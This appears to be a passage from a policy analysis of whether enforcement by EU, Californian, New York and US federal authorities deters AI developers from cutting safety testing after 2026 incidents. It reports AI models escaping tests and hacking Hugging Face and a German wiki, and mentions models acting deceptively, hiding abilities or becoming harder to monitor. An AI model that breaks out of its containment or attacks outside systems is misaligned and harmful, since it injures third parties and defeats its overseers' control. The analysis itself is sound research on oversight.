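The security failures best explain OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI imposed the first ones immediately after the July incident, on the kind of work that had gone wrong. The company said its changes weren't solely a response to that incident, and in August it had a second reason. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after internal tests, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework.

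A developer has selfish reasons to worry about both problems. A model that breaks through security boundaries can damage the developer's own network, and business customers don't want software that exceeds its instructions. Those incentives are much weaker when the danger is to strangers, as when a model could help someone make biological weapons. The pauses therefore don't show that a developer would hold back a reliable, popular model because it might endanger strangers.

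Stopping work may also have put each company at an unusually small competitive disadvantage. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents within weeks of each other, and both stopped some of their work, so neither fell behind a wholly unaffected rival. Under its policy, Anthropic promises more caution when it has a large lead, and a delay generally does less harm to a company in front than to one trying to catch up.

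Staff probably had some influence. NPR reports that OpenAI researchers raised the concerns that led the company to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. That fits the American workplace study in which publicity improved safety only where unions were strong. But OpenAI compressed its GPT-4o tests in 2024 despite employees' complaints. The danger was still hypothetical then, which was no longer true by 2026.

Fear of lawsuits, concern for reputation and plans to sell shares to the public could plausibly motivate companies to test, but there is little direct evidence that they do. A company that carried on after one harmful incident would have a much weaker defence in court after a second. Press reports since late 2025 have described both companies as preparing for stock market listings, which could encourage testing because investors dislike unexpected liabilities. But investors also like rapid growth, so a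 planned listing could equally push a company to release sooner.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on Astra. The July restrictions came before the Commission had that power. In its August post, OpenAI gave security and alignment as the reasons for the pause and did not mention the law. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

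Legal pressure is still hard to exclude as a reason for OpenAI's pause. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development" of any model with the highest level of cyber capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had said only that it couldn't rule out that level, so it was debatable whether the duty applied, and it paused only part of the work. Ignoring the threshold could have led to a legal claim in California, though only the European fine is large enough to matter much to a company of its size. Companies seldom say they complied for fear of a fine, so OpenAI's silence about the law is weak evidence either way. Better evidence would come from a developer whose tests find a serious danger to outsiders when it has had no incident of its own and a competitor is about to launch.

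## AI enforcement so far

Authorities have only just begun to enforce rules on frontier models, so the best data on compliance with an AI testing law comes from hiring software. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have checked whether employers obey it. The law addresses discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, but like the newer laws for frontier developers, it relies on tests that companies arrange themselves and documents they publish.

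### New York City's audits of hiring software

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses it must have it independently audited every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

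For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have concluded that the law doesn't cover it, or might be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have found a reason not to publish.

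*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the rules also let auditors decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from particular periods if it discloses the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list unreliable data among the problems they encountered while building software for these audits.

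In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in about two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

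Better call handling would probably not have produced many more complaints. Applicants learn about the software from the notice, so an employer that illegally fails to post one also keeps them from knowing they have grounds to complain. Applicants who do find out have little to gain from complaining, because a fine goes to the city and doesn't get them a job.

The fines can be substantial, because each day of use can count as a separate violation costing up to $1,500. An employer that used unaudited software for a year could owe more than $500,000. The weak point was detection. The department reviewed very few companies, and if all 17 potential cases were real, it caught about 6% of the violations at the companies it did review.

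Most of the 18 audit reports probably exist because of the law, since few employers would volunteer evidence about bias in their own hiring. But that is a small effect for a law with mandatory audits and daily fines. People who use an AI model are in much the same position as the job applicants, because they can't tell whether the developer tested it for ten days or twenty. But an AI authority has far fewer companies to check.

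### Accusations under California's law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, a rating that requires additional safeguards.

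The Midas Project claimed that those safeguards should have included protection against the model going rogue, for example by acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put this protection in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread its framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI's interpretation is that a High cybersecurity rating alone doesn't require the extra protection, and the company had tried to clarify this in the safety report it released with the model.

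OpenAI wrote an unclear rule and explained it when releasing a model to which it might apply. To win a penalty, California's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct. The accusation concerns safeguards rather than tests, so a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't show that it had cut testing short.

The Midas Project's September accusation is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In that framework, OpenAI says it will assess each new model for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control, then assign it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in any major release since then, which were a preview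 of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the Midas Project said the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that a model escapes human direction.

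Any reader can confirm that the tiers are missing from the system cards, but the claim that this breaks the law is still only an allegation. The omission also doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped testing for loss of control. It may have run the tests without publishing a rating, in which case the dispute is about disclosure.

It is unclear how a court would count violations. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases were one violation, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers counted separately. The hypothetical developer, with $40 billion in annual revenue, takes in $12 million in less than three hours.

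Advocates made a more serious argument in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The general counsel of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity capability, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI was supposed to stop work on such a model until it had specified safeguards, so the risk of a legal claim may have contributed to its decision two weeks later to slow work on Astra.

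These cases show that the law has changed what OpenAI promises. If the Midas Project is right about the older framework, the new one added loss of control as a category. The European rules may be part of the reason, because the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes all four of OpenAI's categories in its list of risks. It is much harder to see from outside whether OpenAI's testing has changed along with its promises.

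The Midas Project found the missing tiers by comparing published promises with published reports, at no cost to the state. Complaints like these can deter developers only if developers expect the Attorney General to act on them.

### The European Commission's questions

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining enforcement powers, the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55, which include testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

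These requests bear more directly on safety testing than anything American authorities have done. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A developer that had skipped external evaluation had to say so or risk a fine for a misleading answer.

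The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from tests. Sources disagree about when. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission contacted both companies about the incidents in October. But according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the specific questions had gone out "last Friday". She was there for the Web Summit, held in the second week of November, so she meant 6 November.

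Her date is more reliable because she spoke on the record about her own department and named the day. The confusion probably arose because the public learned in October who had received the August requests. The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. On 9 October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported an interview in which Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* counts two requests to each company, which fits requests in August and November without a separate one in October. It dates the companies' replies to 24 November.

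According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked in November how many incidents had happened, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers should help establish what changed but may be less helpful in establishing why, since a company under investigation has good reason to present every improvement as its own initiative.

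On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean either company had broken the law, and a decision could take years. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. Frontier developers replace their models several times in two years, so a fine that took this long would concern a model few customers still used.

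Tension with the US could also make the Commission hesitate. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects the investigations to add to the tension. If developers think the Commission will avoid a confrontation with Washington, they will expect a fine much smaller than the legal maximum.

### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

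The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible in the Hugging Face case was an internal research model it had never released. According to the same article, the duties in Article 55 apply once a provider places a model on the market.

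Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, also quotes him calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the authority won't enforce the Act during testing, but can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

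Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. This supports the argument, which Bloomberg attributes to people familiar with the matter, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a company can dispute whether an unreleased research model brings it under that duty.

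The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a model's attack on a real company meets that description. OpenAI could answer that the phrase means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and that nobody planned the attack. The companies may also have a defence based on timing, because they disclosed these incidents in July, before the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August.

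This dispute matters less for a developer considering releasing a model after two weeks of testing instead of four, because the duty to evaluate the model applies once it is on sale, and the Commission can then ask how the developer met that duty before release. The exemption mainly protects a company whose model causes harm without reaching the market.

The exemption's scope could matter a great deal for unreleased models that developers use internally to help build their next model. If Scannell is right, the Act's testing duties may not apply to these models at all. A broad exemption would also give developers a reason to keep a dangerous model for internal use rather than test it to the standard required for sale.

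### Learning about incidents from the press

Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press. She said this was partly because the companies don't always know what their agents have been doing.

This doesn't apply to the best-known cases. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public. That is some evidence that the reporting duty works, since without it a company might let regulators find out when the public does. But the companies made these reports shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine them, so they may have been preparing for its new powers.

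The Next Web describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and outside researchers discovered it before OpenAI or the AI Office did. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the Commission. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, is concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

A hacked company may notice the intrusion and complain, and anyone can see a vandalised website, but shortened tests leave no such trace. If the Commission misses some incidents that have victims, relying on news reports and complaints, as New York City's department did with hiring software, would probably lead it to miss most cases of rushed testing.

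The Commission has better ways to learn about tests than about incidents. Signatories of the Code of Practice must send it a report on each model's evaluations, and the August requests covered external testing whether or not anyone had complained. Mätzler also lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a new lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Staff numbers limit how closely the Commission can read what it receives. The AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Virkkunen's answer to a parliamentary question (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That was little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August, although only some of those companies make the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to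 monitor AI companies.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Verification would raise the chance of detecting weak tests more than another round of questions would, because a developer can answer a question about its testing truthfully without revealing that the test was poor.

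### American inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported the subpoenas, and a spokesperson confirmed them to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

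The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. No American federal law requires frontier developers to run particular safety tests, so the agency would have to show that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. A developer that advertised thorough testing and then rushed it might have deceived consumers. The FTC could also accuse a developer that had promised nothing of unfairness, since it has used its powers against companies that failed to reasonably protect customers' data.

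The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It normally obtains an order, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid nothing when it settled privacy charges in 2012, but paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. This approach resembles Harrington's scheme for concentrating enforcement on past violators, and it would have the same weakness in a race. The 2012 order also required regular outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme. PwC, which Facebook hired to do them, reported in 2017 that the company's privacy controls were working.

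The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Such liability gives developers a reason to contain their tests properly, but it also makes testing riskier for them. Some might respond by running fewer dangerous-capability tests, as Anthropic did when it temporarily stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. If developers are penalized for careless testing, they would also need to be penalized for skipping tests.

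State officials are also taking action, though not always over safety testing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The case, which concerns young people's safety and mental health, may make OpenAI test more carefully for harm to teenagers, but it gives the company little reason to spend longer checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

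The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. In the race models, voluntary commitments reduced unsafe conduct because breaking them slowed a developer down. The accord could still help if customers or investors punished a company for failing to appoint an auditor, but they would struggle to judge the auditor's quality.

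### Separating enforcement from the incidents

Any change in testing since the summer of 2026 has at least two possible causes, because the incidents and the first enforcement actions came so close together:

| Date in 2026 | Incidents and company decisions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models hacked outside organisations | |
| 2 August | | The European Commission gains the power to fine |
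| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | |
| 24 August | | First European information requests |
| September | OpenAI suspends training of its most capable models, then withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | The FTC confirms its investigation |
| 14 October | | FTC subpoenas |
| 6 November | | Further European questions |

A developer that now tests for longer may fear the Commission, or it may fear that its next model will hack somebody.

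Companies that had no incident of their own would make a useful comparison. More than 30 companies received the August requests, and Borak names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as having had high-profile hacking incidents. If several of the others hired external evaluators in September, the requests would be a plausible cause. News of the hacks could also have prompted them, but a company reacting to it would probably have started in July.

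Researchers would need dated testing records to see whether enforcement stops developers from cutting safety testing. For each release, the records should show when testing began and ended, which tests the developer ran and with what settings, how long outside evaluators had, and whether a competitor had recently launched a model. The reports that developers send to the AI Office contain some of this information. The Commission could publish industry-wide figures, such as the median number of days spent on testing, without exposing any company's methods.

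Measuring the effect of a fine would still take a long time. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and the share of releases that get at least 20 business days of testing rises from 50% before the first fine to 75% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, researchers would need about 58 releases from before the fine and another 58 from after it, or nearly two and a half years of data for each period. In practice they would need more, because releases from the same company tend to resemble each other.

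Comparing one company's legal duties with its voluntary commitments might give a quicker answer. In its SB 53 framework, OpenAI promises to publish risk tiers, and it can be penalized under the law for leaving them out. If OpenAI began publishing the tiers after a penalty but left comparable parts of its voluntary policy unchanged, enforcement would be the likely reason, because a general fear of rogue models would probably have led it to improve both.

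Internal documents could show motives directly. Investigators used minutes and emails to learn why Boeing played down its flight software, and the FTC's subpoenas may produce similar records from AI developers. The most useful record would be a message written just after a rival's launch, in which a manager proposes cutting safety tests short and someone replies that the company could be fined.
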